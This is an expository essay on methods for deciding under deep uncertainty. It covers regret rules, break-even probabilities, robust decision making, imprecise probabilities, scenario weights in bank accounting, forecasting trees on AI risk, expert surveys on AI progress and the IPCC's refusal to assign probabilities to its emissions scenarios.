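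British officials have used least worst regret to decide how much electricity generating capacity to buy several years ahead. Anderson and Zachary understand why public bodies like the method, since such decisions can matter a great deal to individual firms and a clear-cut procedure protects officials from suspicions of favouritism. National Grid said in 2015 that the method did not depend on the probabilities of future outcomes, provided the cases considered "cover a range of credible outcomes".

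That condition reintroduces likelihood. If the minister's advisers leave out fast progress because they don't find it credible, both rules favour modest preparation instead of heavy preparation. Wheatcroft and colleagues point out that anyone who omits a scenario for being unlikely has already judged its probability, and might as well ask how to use that judgement better. Anderson and Zachary think planners often replace arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

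The choice matters so much because very few scenarios determine the result. In *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, Zachary (2016) considers planners who choose a level of something, such as generating capacity, when the cost curve in each scenario is bowl-shaped. He proves that under either rule two scenarios always determine the result, and the costs in the others can change considerably without affecting it. In many applications these two are the extremes, which planners usually know least about. The government's table has only three options, but with minimax regret the slow and fast progress scenarios still determine the result, and the advisers could refine the middle scenario without changing that result.

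The minimax regret choice can also depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose an official suggests selling the national computing centre. The government would gain 20 billion if progress were slow, but would lose 40 billion if it were middling and 130 billion if it were fast, because it would have to rent the computing power back. The sale has a maximum regret of 100 billion, so the minister rejects it. But it raises the best result under slow progress from 0 to 20 billion, which increases the largest regret of heavy preparation to 35 billion. The largest regret of modest preparation is still 30 billion, so she now prepares modestly. A firm that hoped to win the contract for modest preparation would have a reason to suggest the sale. Anderson and Zachary warn that planners who use minimax regret to choose between firms' projects can be manipulated.

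### Break-even probabilities

The minister can instead calculate how probable fast progress would have to be for her best choice to change. This is its break-even probability. Suppose her advisers agree on 35% for middle progress, and call the disputed probability of fast progress p. Slow progress then has a probability of 0.65 − p, and the expected losses in billions are:

- Wait: 7 + 100p
- Modest preparation: 7.45 + 55p
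- Heavy preparation: 16.05 + 15p

Waiting and modest preparation have the same expected loss when 45p = 0.45, or p = 1%. Modest and heavy preparation have the same expected loss when 40p = 8.6, or p = 21.5%. Waiting is therefore best below 1%, modest preparation between 1% and 21.5%, and heavy preparation above 21.5%.

The advisers now have an easier question to settle, which is whether the chance of fast progress is above 21.5%. One who thinks it is 3% and one who thinks it is 15% can both recommend modest preparation without resolving their difference. An adviser who thinks it is 30% only has to convince them that it is above 21.5%. If the estimates are all close to 21.5%, it matters little which option they choose, because the wrong choice adds 0.4 billion to expected losses for each percentage point between the probability and 21.5%.

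The advisers should check how far the break-even probabilities depend on their other assumptions. The upper one stays between one sixth and one quarter whatever the probability of middle progress. The lower one is less stable. If middle progress has a probability of 20%, waiting is best only while the probability of fast progress is below about 5%, and if middle progress has a probability above about 38%, waiting is never best. The break-even probabilities also depend on the loss estimates. If heavy preparation would cost 45 billion under fast progress instead of 30 billion, the upper one rises from 21.5% to about 34%.

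Someone still has to judge whether the probability is above or below the threshold. A planner who thinks probability does not apply to AI scenarios has no more basis for saying "above 21.5%" than for saying "30%". An adviser who puts the probability anywhere from 5% to 60% knows that the choice depends on whether it exceeds 21.5%, but can't say whether it does.

### Robust decision making

When only one probability is disputed, the minister can find the break-even point by hand. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making for problems with many uncertainties. They start with a plan and look for the futures in which it would fail, which they call running the analysis backward. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water in Southern California, used the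 method. The agency's 2005 plan relied on using 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, and ignored climate change.

The people involved in the decision first agree on their goals, options and uncertainties. Analysts then run a computer model many times with different assumptions. For the water plan, they used 200 cases that varied the future climate, the agency's success in carrying out the plan, and economic conditions. The agency counted the plan as a failure if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of the cases.

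Next, the analysts search the results for conditions that separate the failures from the successes. The plan was vulnerable to high costs only when three of the six uncertain factors changed together: at least 10% less rain and snow, at least 3% less of it soaking into the aquifers, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water than expected. Scenarios found this way have clear boundaries, because the analysts define them by whether the plan works.

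Finally, the participants look for ways to repair the plan and compare their costs. The agency could keep the same early investments but check supply and demand every five years and act if the gap grew too large. This change alone reduced the failures from about 120 to about 30. The agency chose to add more recycling and more storage of water from wet years, which reduced the number to 25.

The minister could use the same approach to improve on her three options. Suppose officials design a plan that starts with modest preparation and expands quickly if AI systems pass certain tests. In this invented example, which assumes that the tests give enough warning, the plan loses 6 billion under slow progress, 13 billion under middle progress and 38 billion under fast progress. If middle progress has a 35% probability, this plan is the best of the four whenever the probability of fast progress is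 between about 4% and 45%. Advisers who put that probability at 5%, 15% and 30% could all support it.

Analysts consider probabilities last, for whatever risks remain. In 2007, Congress was considering whether to renew a law under which the federal government shared insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks. RAND's analysts ran a model with thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain factors to see whether the law would save taxpayers money. Two factors mattered most: the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, about twice those of 11 September 2001, and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would pay for. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had assumed that Congress would pay nothing, and concluded that the law would cost taxpayers money, but at almost any other level of compensation it would have saved money. Members of Congress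 only had to decide whether it was realistic to expect no compensation after such an attack. Congress renewed the law. RAND says its analysis contributed significantly to the debate, though Congress might have renewed the law anyway.

Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues make the general case for this order of work in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (2004), a response to proposals that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change describe uncertainty with probabilities agreed by experts. They call the usual approach "predict-then-act", in which experts estimate the probabilities and analysts then rank the policies. They argue that it breaks down when people do not know or cannot agree on how the system works, how likely the inputs are, or which outcomes matter most. Experts' probabilities may then be wrong, and politicians will tend to believe the ones that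 suit their existing values.

They distinguish two uses of probability. One is to make a claim about the world, which could be wrong, such as "The Earth is less likely to warm by 4.5°C than by 2.5°C if carbon dioxide doubles." The other is to summarize how policies compare, as in "This policy is better for anyone who thinks warming above 3.5°C is more likely than not." People who disagree about the climate can all accept the second kind of statement. In an earlier study, Lempert and Schlesinger found that the choice between near-term climate policies depended mainly on the probabilities of severe damage and of a highly variable climate. They could then map how high these two probabilities would have to be before a government should abandon a robust policy for another.

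This is a good reason to describe uncertainty by its effect on a decision, but this approach works best for a known decision with a manageable number of options. An international panel writing for every government, company and city can't run a separate analysis for each reader. Lempert and colleagues admit that their approach is in many ways more subjective than the usual one. Analysts choose the models, the range of inputs and the strategies, and any of these choices could hide a weakness. Where the problem is scientifically well defined or there are few ways to hedge, they think predict-then-act is probably more useful.

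Counting cases also risks bringing back the assumption that all cases are equally likely. The water plan failed in about 60% of the simulated cases, but this does not mean it has a 60% chance of failing, because the share depends on which assumptions the analysts included. If they had added more dry futures, the share would probably have risen.

### Sets of probabilities

The minister could also keep all her advisers' estimates. This approach, called imprecise probability, represents uncertainty with the set of all probabilities consistent with the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes the set as a "credal committee" whose members each have precise opinions. The members can be real people or one person's conflicting views. Suppose the minister's three advisers agree on 35% for middle progress but give fast progress 5%, 15% and 30%. The table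 shows the expected losses under each adviser's estimates, in billions, with the lowest in bold.

| Chance of fast progress | Wait | Modest preparation | Heavy preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.0 | **10.2** | 16.8 |
| 15% | 22.0 | **15.7** | 18.3 |
| 30% | 37.0 | 24.0 | **20.6** |

All three prefer modest preparation to waiting, so the minister can rule out waiting. She could average their probabilities to choose between the other two options, but an average can contain beliefs that nobody holds. Suppose two advisers agree that a new law and a chip shortage are unrelated. One gives each event a probability of one third, and the other gives each two thirds. Their average for each event is 50%, so the probability of both happening would be 25% if the events were unrelated. But the average of their probabilities for both happening is about 28%, which implies that one event makes the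 other more likely.

A cautious minister could choose the option whose highest expected loss in the table is lowest, which is heavy preparation, at 20.6 billion. Decision theorists call this rule gamma-maximin. It would be the same as the minimax rule if the set of probabilities contained every possible value, and the same as minimising expected loss if the set contained only one.

Gamma-maximin can select an option that no member thinks best. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) gives an example in which a coin's probability of landing heads is between 28% and 70%, and a person can choose among six bets. One pays 2.35 whatever happens, and gamma-maximin selects it because every other bet has a lower expected payoff at some probability in that range. But for any particular probability, another bet has a higher expected payoff. If she can divide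 her stake, she can guarantee herself 2.40 by putting a fifth on a bet that pays 4 for tails and nothing for heads, and the rest on one that pays 2 for tails and 3 for heads.

Other rules narrow the options without always selecting one. Under E-admissibility, the minister keeps any option that at least one adviser thinks best, which here means modest and heavy preparation. Under maximality, she drops an option only if every adviser prefers the same alternative to it. In Troffaes's example, maximality keeps the bet that pays 2.35, but E-admissibility excludes it. Under either rule, the minister may still have to choose between the remaining options on other grounds, such as which is easier to reverse. The philosopher Bradley, whose thesis defends sets of probabilities, reached largely negative conclusions about making decisions with them.

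The philosopher Adam Elga objected that people who use sets of probabilities can turn down free money. Suppose someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias is offered two bets, one after the other. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. Each bet looks bad under some of the probabilities in her set, so she may refuse both, although taking both would earn her 5 for certain. The ministry that waited while the treasury bought insurance made the same sort of mistake. Elga claimed that no rule for sets of probabilities could forbid this, but he later accepted that at least one does. Others reply that refusing both bets is a reasonable response to not knowing the coin's bias.

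A set of probabilities is most useful if it leaves out some extreme opinions. If the set includes every probability of fast progress from 0 to 100%, it will still cover that whole range after any amount of ordinary evidence, because such evidence cannot change a probability of 0% or 100%. The three advisers' narrower range does shift. Suppose an AI system passes the test from the earlier example, a result three times as likely under fast progress as under slow progress. The advisers' probabilities of fast progress rise from 5%, 15% and 30% to about 14%, 35% and 56%, and two of them now prefer heavy preparation. After two more independent results of the same strength, all three would prefer it.

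## How weighted sets and scenario trees are built

The minister's three advisers each arrived with a probability for fast progress. An organisation that wants to publish a weighted set, meaning scenarios with a probability for each, needs a procedure for producing the probabilities. Some procedures combine hundreds of small judgements. In others, experts divide 100% among a few finished scenarios.

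### Combining many factors

BASICS, the software that Millett used at Battelle, produced scenarios and their likelihoods together. A team chose up to 24 factors that could affect its question, such as interest rates or electric car sales, and defined two to four possible outcomes for each by a target year. Experts filled in a table with each outcome's influence on the others. The program used these cross-impact values to push each outcome's starting probability up to 1 or down to 0, and the outcomes that reached 1 made up a complete scenario. It then ranked the scenarios by how often they came up. A team could also use the model to test a disruptive event or a new strategy.

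This improves on a grid of four stories, which has room for only two factors. But 24 factors with three outcomes each would need a table of nearly 5,000 cells, and few experts can have a considered opinion about every one. The ranking is also easy to misread, because a scenario that comes up in a third of the program's runs has a one-in-three chance only if the runs sample possible futures in proportion to their likelihood. Millett does not say whether they do.

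### Weights that an accounting rule requires

Banks in many countries, including Britain and the members of the European Union, have to weight economic scenarios under the international accounting standard IFRS 9, which took effect in 2018. The standard requires them to set money aside for the loan losses they expect, and to base the amount on a probability-weighted range of possible outcomes rather than the most likely one alone.

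Suppose a bank would lose 6 million in a strong economy, 10 million in its base case and 25 million in a recession, and gives these scenarios probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%. Its expected loss is 0.2 × 6 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 25, or 13.7 million. If it prepared only for the base case, it would set aside 10 million, which is 3.7 million too little by its own estimates, because a recession adds far more to losses than a strong economy removes.

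For the same reason, the bank has to average the losses, not the economic conditions. If unemployment is 4%, 5% and 7% in the three scenarios, the weighted average is 5.4%. A bank that ran its loss model once, at 5.4%, might estimate losses of 12 million, because that run would leave out the recession that causes most of the losses.

Banks set their scenario weights in different ways. Lloyds Banking Group has given 30% each to an upside, a base case and a downside, and 10% to a severe downside. It simulates many paths for the economy, ranks them by the credit losses they would cause, and draws its scenarios from different parts of the ranking. The severe downside therefore represents roughly the worst tenth of the simulated paths. The bank sets the share of paths each scenario represents before choosing the scenario, so it doesn't have to judge how likely a finished story is, but the weights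 are only as good as the simulation. HSBC has usually given 75% to a central scenario based on outside forecasts, 10% each to an upside and a downside, and 5% to a severe downside, and its managers have changed the weights when they thought the risks were unusual. The two banks could hold the same view of the economy, because a central scenario weighted at 75% represents a much wider range of futures than one weighted at 30%.

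Managers who adjust weights by judgement also have a motive to adjust them in their own favour. In the invented case, moving ten percentage points from the recession to the strong economy cuts the provision from 13.7 million to 11.8 million and adds the difference to reported profit. A cautious manager might distort the weights in the other direction, giving a recession extra weight because it matters more. McBurney and Parsons (2013), in *Formalizing Scenario Analysis*, allow such weights, which can measure either likelihood or importance and need not add up to 1. IFRS 9 requires an unbiased estimate, so its weights have to be probabilities. The 25 million already reflects how serious a recession would be, so raising the recession's weight as well would count that seriousness twice.

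### Reading a scenario tree

A scenario tree is a diagram in which each branch has a probability given the branches before it. Suppose the government's adviser thinks there is a 30% chance that AI systems will pass an agreed set of tests by the end of next year. She puts the probability of fast progress at 40% if they pass and 10% if they fail.

| Tests | Progress | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Fast | 0.30 × 0.40 = 12% |
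| Pass | Slow or middle | 0.30 × 0.60 = 18% |
| Fail | Fast | 0.70 × 0.10 = 7% |
| Fail | Slow or middle | 0.70 × 0.90 = 63% |

Her overall probability of fast progress is 12% + 7%, or 19%. If she sees the systems pass, it rises to 40%. She has worked out in advance how much that result should change her estimate, so she will find it harder to explain away.

The tree can also show whether the government should wait for the test results. With middle progress at 35%, her 19% is below the 21.5% at which heavy preparation breaks even, so if the government must choose now, it should prepare modestly, at an expected loss of 17.9 billion. If it could wait, and middle progress stayed at 35% either way, it would prepare heavily after a pass, with an expected loss of 22.05 billion, and modestly after a failure, with an expected loss of 12.95 billion. Weighted by the chance of each result, these losses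 average 15.7 billion, so knowing the result before choosing is worth about 2.2 billion. Delay usually has a cost, though, and if starting heavy preparation a year late added more than 7.4 billion to its losses, the government would do better to choose now.

Trees help people catch their own inconsistencies. If the adviser had first put the overall chance of fast progress at 10%, she could have seen from the tree that the branch through a pass alone contributes 12%.

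A tree is less useful for working out how to change the future. If the tests in the example only reveal how quickly AI is improving, a government that banned them would learn less, but the probability of fast progress would stay at 19%. The diagram looks the same whether the first event causes the outcome or only signals it, so a planner who wants to intervene has to ask which.

Trees also grow quickly. Four yes-or-no events produce 16 endings, and ten produce 1,024. Most of the probabilities in a large tree would concern combinations of events that nobody has thought about carefully.

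### Tying long scenarios to short questions

In a 2020 article in *Foreign Affairs*, Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock, who ran the forecasting tournaments, proposed that planners write scenarios about the distant future and identify clusters of questions with near-term answers that would indicate which scenario was emerging. Forecasters would then give probabilities for those questions. For the port, the questions might be whether the canal company raises its first loan by next June, whether the government buys the land, and whether a shipping line signs a contract. Planners who refuse to give probabilities for 2040 can accept this, because the forecasters give probabilities only for events that will soon show whether they were right.

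The hard part is connecting the answers to the scenarios. Suppose a planner gives the rival canal a 20% chance, and each of the three events is three times as likely if the canal is going to open as if it isn't. One event should raise her estimate to 43%, and all three should raise it to 87% if each is separate evidence. But if the bank lends, the government buys and the shipping line signs because of the same optimistic engineering report, the three events together may be little more evidence than one, and her estimate should stay nearer 43%. The planner therefore has to judge how much the questions in a cluster overlap.

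Tetlock and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute developed a way to find good short-run questions. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues applied it to the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people remaining alive. They interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, for about an hour each. Each interviewee gave a probability of extinction and then named events before 2100 that would change it substantially. Each event had to have at least a 10% chance, given the earlier branches of the tree. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

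They turned the answers into 75 questions with precise conditions. For example, "AI takes power away from people" became a list of thresholds, including AI systems preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election by 2030. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their estimate of the probability of extinction.

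The researchers scored each question by its value of information, which here means how much uncertainty the answer is expected to remove. If U is the outcome and C the event in the question, it is:

H(U) − [P(C) × H(U given C) + P(not C) × H(U given not C)]

H measures uncertainty. For a probability p it equals −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and largest when p is one half. In the adviser's tree, H is 0.486 for her starting probability of 19%, 0.673 after a pass and 0.325 after a failure. Weighted by the chances of a pass (30%) and a failure (70%), the last two average 0.429, so the tests remove about 12% of her uncertainty on average. The expected reduction is small for an event that would greatly change the probability but almost certainly won't happen, and for a likely event that would change it little.

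### What the trees showed about AI risk

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 questions from the interviews with ten of the most popular AI questions on two public forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular questions. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). The gap was similar for later questions but not statistically significant.

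The result is less surprising than it sounds, because nobody wrote the popular questions to help forecast extinction, and the researchers had mostly chosen the interview questions for their high scores in a quick first round, where some of the scores came from the same eight people. The scores were also low. The best question reduced the superforecasters' uncertainty by an average of 6.3%, and the best popular question reduced it by 0.28%. The former asked whether, by 2050, AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people and a panel of experts would then find that the global response had not noticeably reduced the risk.

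Single respondents also strongly influenced some of the rankings. The question about AI taking power away from people ranked first among those resolving by 2030, removing 3.6% of the uncertainty on average, largely because of one superforecaster for whom it removed 25%. That person gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, so half of the person's extinction estimate came from cases in which the event happened. The other superforecasters thought the event much likelier and would have changed their extinction estimates far less.

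Seven superforecasters then completed a full tree. They gave probabilities adding up to 100% to the 16 possible combinations of four events, and estimated the probability of extinction in each. On average, they put the overall risk of extinction at 0.94%. Their estimate would fall to about a third of that if none of the four events happened, and rise to almost 11 times that if all four did. A simplified version of the tree has two events, that engineered pathogens capable of causing extinction become feasible and that AI causes mass deaths. The combination in which both happen had a probability of only 2.8%, but the risk of extinction in it was 6.2%, so it accounted for nearly a fifth of the total risk.

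The same forecasters had given an average of 0.25% some months earlier. Two of them had raised their estimates sharply, one from 1% to 4.2%, either because of events in the meantime or because working through the branches had changed their minds. The averaging method may also have inflated the total, because the researchers averaged the probabilities of the branches and the risks within them separately. Suppose one person thinks a warning event has a 50% chance and a 2% risk of disaster if it happens, and another thinks it has a 10% chance and a 30% risk. Multiplying each person's figures gives a 1% and a 3% chance of disaster following the event, an average of 2%. Averaging first gives a 30% chance of the event and a 16% risk, which multiply to 4.8%.

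The trees also exposed a problem that better arithmetic can't solve. One question asked whether, by 2070, the world would still lack a highly capable AI system with good evidence of being aligned, meaning that it reliably does what its makers intend. Eleven experts, who on average put the risk of extinction at about 17%, answered a selection of the questions. Those who saw this one said on average that a "yes" would raise their estimate by half. The superforecasters said it would lower theirs by a fifth, perhaps because they took the absence of aligned AI as a sign that highly capable AI would not exist. The essay *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* describes people who disagree as thinking with different primitives, meaning that they divide the question into different pieces. A single tree that combines everybody's numbers can hide this, so it is more honest, though clumsier,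 to show each side's tree separately.

McCaslin and colleagues say that small samples limit their findings and that the process was labour-intensive. To save the experts' time, collaborators who knew their views chose questions for them in the first round, but these choices poorly predicted which questions the experts later found informative. One question the researchers had picked at random from the bottom half of the list ranked second among the experts' 2030 questions. The most important limitation is that participants only predicted how they would change their minds. Researchers can start checking those predictions in 2030, when the first questions resolve. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets anyone forecast the extinction question, the four best indicators, and the extinction question conditional on each indicator.

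### Expert weights on AI progress

A simpler method is to write a few scenarios and ask many experts to divide 100% probability among them. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, did this between October 2025 and February 2026 with three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that would take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and can do years of research in months or days. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a human, but nobody had to have adopted it.

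The table shows the average probabilities, rounded.

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 economists | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| 52 AI industry and policy experts | 38% | 46% | 16% |
| 38 superforecasters | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| 401 members of the public | 41% | 41% | 18% |

The groups look alike, but members within each disagreed widely. The middle half of the AI experts gave the slow scenario between 16.5% and 60%, and the middle half of the economists gave the rapid scenario between about 7% and 20%. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts and used answers from only 121. They adjusted the economists' results for experience and location, which made little difference, but they could not adjust for whatever made people willing to spend about eight hours on a survey.

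Respondents estimated the probability that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best overall match at the end of 2030. Because the panel has to choose the closest of the three, the scenarios cover every outcome, including mixed ones such as fast progress in software and slow progress in robotics. But this means the labels cover more than the descriptions do. If AI stopped improving in 2026, for example, that would count as slow progress, although it would fall short of the slow scenario.

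An earlier survey shows how easily such weights can change meaning between the question and the summary. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and forecasters through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In 2025 it asked them what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the closest match to the world. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's launch post, reported the answers as chances, with 28% for slow progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) criticised the way the question made people choose among three scenarios. In a comment on the launch post, Bouchard also questioned whether the figures were probabilities at all. Bouchard was right about this. A pollster who expects a party to win 23% of the vote does not think it has a 23% chance of winning the election. By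 December the institute had reworded its summary to state that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists" will say the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

In February 2026, LEAP used a shorter version of the survey by Karger and colleagues, and its experts were more inclined to expect rapid progress. The median LEAP economist gave the rapid scenario 20% and the slow scenario 25%, compared with 10% and 40% in the original survey. LEAP surveyed different economists, who also answered later on average, and either difference could explain the gap.

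The gap is large enough to change a decision. If the government's three scenarios had these definitions, the medians from the original survey would make modest preparation the best choice, with an expected loss of 14.0 billion against 18.0 billion for heavy preparation. The LEAP economists' medians add up to 95%, because medians taken separately need not sum to 100%. Scaled up to 100%, they would make heavy preparation the better choice, with an expected loss of 19.7 billion against 20.3 billion for modest preparation.

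Experts who agreed on the weights might still disagree about long-run economic growth, but in some disputes the weights matter a great deal. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with two invented forecasters. The first gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% a year if it happens and 2% otherwise, an average of 4.4%. The second gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% or 2.4%, an average of about 2.8%. If the second adopted the first one's probability, the second's average would rise to about 3.8%, closing two thirds of the gap.

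In the actual forecasts, the median economist expected annual growth around 2050 of 2.5% overall and 3.5% after rapid progress. About 69% of the total variation in the economists' and AI experts' forecasts came from individual forecasters' uncertainty about growth within a scenario, and 26% came from disagreement between forecasters about growth within a scenario. Differences between the scenarios accounted for less than 5%. The researchers combined the slow and moderate scenarios for this calculation and capped very high growth forecasts, which probably understates the importance of rapid progress somewhat. Even so, these experts would keep most of their uncertainty about growth if they knew which scenario would come true. Planners who care about growth might do better to define scenarios by how the economy responds to AI.

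Surveys that repeat a question can also show how the weights change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026 to a question about how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale of technologies. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to a "technology of the century" such as electricity, 24% to a "technology of the millennium" such as agriculture, and 11% to the level above, which is for events like the rise of humans. Among the experts who had also answered in summer 2025, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

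The same survey also asked a question that would be settled much sooner, about the longest software tasks an AI system would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long they take a human expert. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, up from the 1.5 hours AI had reached when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. AI had already made most of the progress the experts expected by December.

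## The IPCC emissions scenarios and the refusal to assign probabilities

Researchers who surveyed experts about AI averaged the experts' probabilities and published the results, even though the experts disagreed widely. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, published no probabilities with its Special Report on Emissions Scenarios (SRES) in 2000. The report contains 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100, none of which includes new policies to limit climate change. The IPCC presented them as "equally valid with no assigned probabilities of occurrence". Climate scientists argued about this decision for years. Many people used the scenarios, so there is a long record of how readers treat scenarios without probabilities.

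### Forty scenarios and no "business as usual"

The writing team started with four storylines. In A1, economies grow very fast, regional incomes converge and the world's population peaks around 2050. In A2, regions remain self-reliant, population keeps growing and technology changes slowly. B1 has the same population as A1 but moves towards services and clean technology, and B2 combines local solutions with moderate growth. Six modelling teams turned these storylines into quantitative scenarios. A1 has three variants: A1FI relies on fossil fuels, A1T relies mostly on other energy sources, and A1B uses a balance of the two. With A2, B1 and B2, this makes six groups of scenarios, and the IPCC picked one scenario to illustrate each.

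The SRES scenarios differ widely in their emissions by 2100. According to the climate scientist Mike Hulme's review of SRES, *40 ways to change a world climate* (Times Higher Education, 2001), the world emits just over 5 billion tonnes of carbon a year by then in B1 and up to 30 billion, more than four times the level when he was writing, in A1.

The IPCC had already seen researchers treat one of its scenarios as the central case. Its 1990 assessment used a "business-as-usual" scenario and three variants. In 1992 it published six scenarios, IS92a to IS92f, without recommending any as the standard, but most researchers used IS92a. Hulme says it quickly became the default for climate modelling and for studies of impacts and policy. A 1995 review for the IPCC urged analysts to use the full range, apparently with little effect.

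Hulme praised SRES for abandoning the "business as usual" scenario. He thought it was arrogant and dangerous to limit climate modelling to one preferred future, and pointed out that Shell routinely considered several. One of Shell's pioneering scenario planners had contributed to SRES, so the tradition Wack began at Shell influenced the IPCC directly.

### What the IPCC meant by refusing

The IPCC's statements about likelihood are hard to reconcile. SRES says that the IPCC does not assign probabilities to individual scenarios and that there is no "best-guess" scenario. This is only a decision about what to publish. The IPCC's 2001 assessment went further, claiming that probabilities "cannot be rigorously assigned" to assumptions about the long-range future. But SRES also says that the four scenarios used as markers for the storylines are "no more or less likely" than any others. Taken literally,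 this means that each marker is exactly as likely as every other scenario in the set.

Schenk and Lensink (2007), in *Communicating uncertainty in the IPCC's greenhouse gas emissions scenarios*, found another inconsistency: SRES treats its scenarios as "equally possible" and has no business-as-usual case, but some of its authors elsewhere described B2 as "dynamics-as-usual". Schenk and Lensink reasonably ask how policymakers can be expected to cope if SRES's own authors struggle with its message.

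Readers who took "equally valid" to mean "equally likely" also had to decide whether to count storylines or scenario groups. A1 has a probability of 25% if the four storylines are equally likely, but 50% if the six groups are, because three of the groups belong to A1. The probability of A1's fossil-fuel variant also doubles, from about 8% to about 17%. The IPCC did warn that the distribution of its scenarios does not represent how likely they are.

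SRES relied on plausibility instead, judged by a review of published scenarios, tests with different models, and peer review. Ian Castles and David Henderson objected to how SRES measured economic output and to its assumption that poor countries would largely catch up with rich ones, and *The Economist* took up their criticism. Several scenarios have income per person growing by more than 3% a year for a century. Schenk and Lensink call this implausible because growth over half a century has never exceeded 3% a year. But their own figures put Japan's growth at up to 8% a year between 1950 and 1973, which would have multiplied incomes almost sixfold in 23 years, whereas fifty years at 3% would multiply them by only 4.4. Still, a century of such growth across whole regions is a much stronger assumption than a few decades in one country. Because SRES gave no probabilities, readers could not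 tell whether the SRES team regarded such growth as a normal prospect or a remote one.

### Schneider's objection

The IPCC used the new scenarios in its 2001 assessment, which projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C from 1990 to 2100. The top of the previous range had been 3.5°C. The IPCC did not say how likely any part of the new range was.

In *Nature* that year, Stephen Schneider of Stanford University objected that users would pick scenarios arbitrarily or assume they were all equally likely. He combined SRES scenarios with estimates of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles. The share of results above a dangerous level of warming depended on which scenarios and sensitivities he included.

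The reason is simple. If the scenarios cover every case, the probability of exceeding, say, 3.5°C is:

P(above 3.5°C) = sum over all scenarios of P(scenario) × P(above 3.5°C, given that scenario)

Climate models can help estimate the last term, but without values for P(scenario), readers have to supply their own to get an answer.

Schneider compares A1FI, a fossil-fuel path, with A1T, a high-technology path, in *Climate Change* (2006) and on his website to show how much the probabilities of scenarios matter. He used low, median and high climate sensitivities of 1.1°C, 2°C and 6.8°C from another study. Warming passes 3.5°C before 2100 with both the median and the high sensitivity under A1FI, but only with the high one under A1T. Suppose the chance of passing 3.5°C is 60% under A1FI and 20% under A1T (invented figures consistent with this pattern). Someone who thinks the two paths equally likely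 would put the overall chance at 40%, while someone who gives A1FI only one chance in ten would put it at 24%.

Schneider accepted that a single scenario has essentially no probability, and wanted the IPCC to assign probabilities to storylines instead. He also accepted that these probabilities would be subjective and that experts might have little confidence in them. But he argued that if scientists did not provide them, politicians would have to guess what the scientists thought.

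To show that odds matter, he asked why governments aren't all working to stop the next ten-kilometre asteroid. The impact would be catastrophic, but he puts the odds at about one in 100 million a year. The example shows why governments need odds, but not that climate scientists can supply them. Geologists have a record of past impacts, while climate scientists have no comparable record from which to estimate the odds of different paths through the twenty-first century.

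Schneider also asked his lecture audiences whether B1, a world of egalitarian sharing, was more probable than A1FI, a world of business as usual and personal gain. Of the thousands of people who raised their hands over the years, no more than half a dozen chose B1. The audiences were not forecasting panels, and his description of the two worlds invited a cynical answer. Still, the result makes it hard to believe that readers who thought about the two scenarios would treat them as equally likely.

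### The replies

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, two of the scientists behind SRES, replied in *Nature* two months later with *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They argued that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which is most likely. They thought the natural sciences' idea of probability, based on repeated experiments, did not carry over to societies.

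The IPCC's fourth assessment (2007) summarised the debate and reported a more practical reason. The lead authors had agreed unanimously that no method of assigning probabilities to a 100-year climate forecast was accepted widely enough, or documented well enough, to pass the IPCC's review. They said it was difficult to predict social and economic trends after 2050, agree on a range for climate sensitivity, and allow for abrupt changes in the climate.

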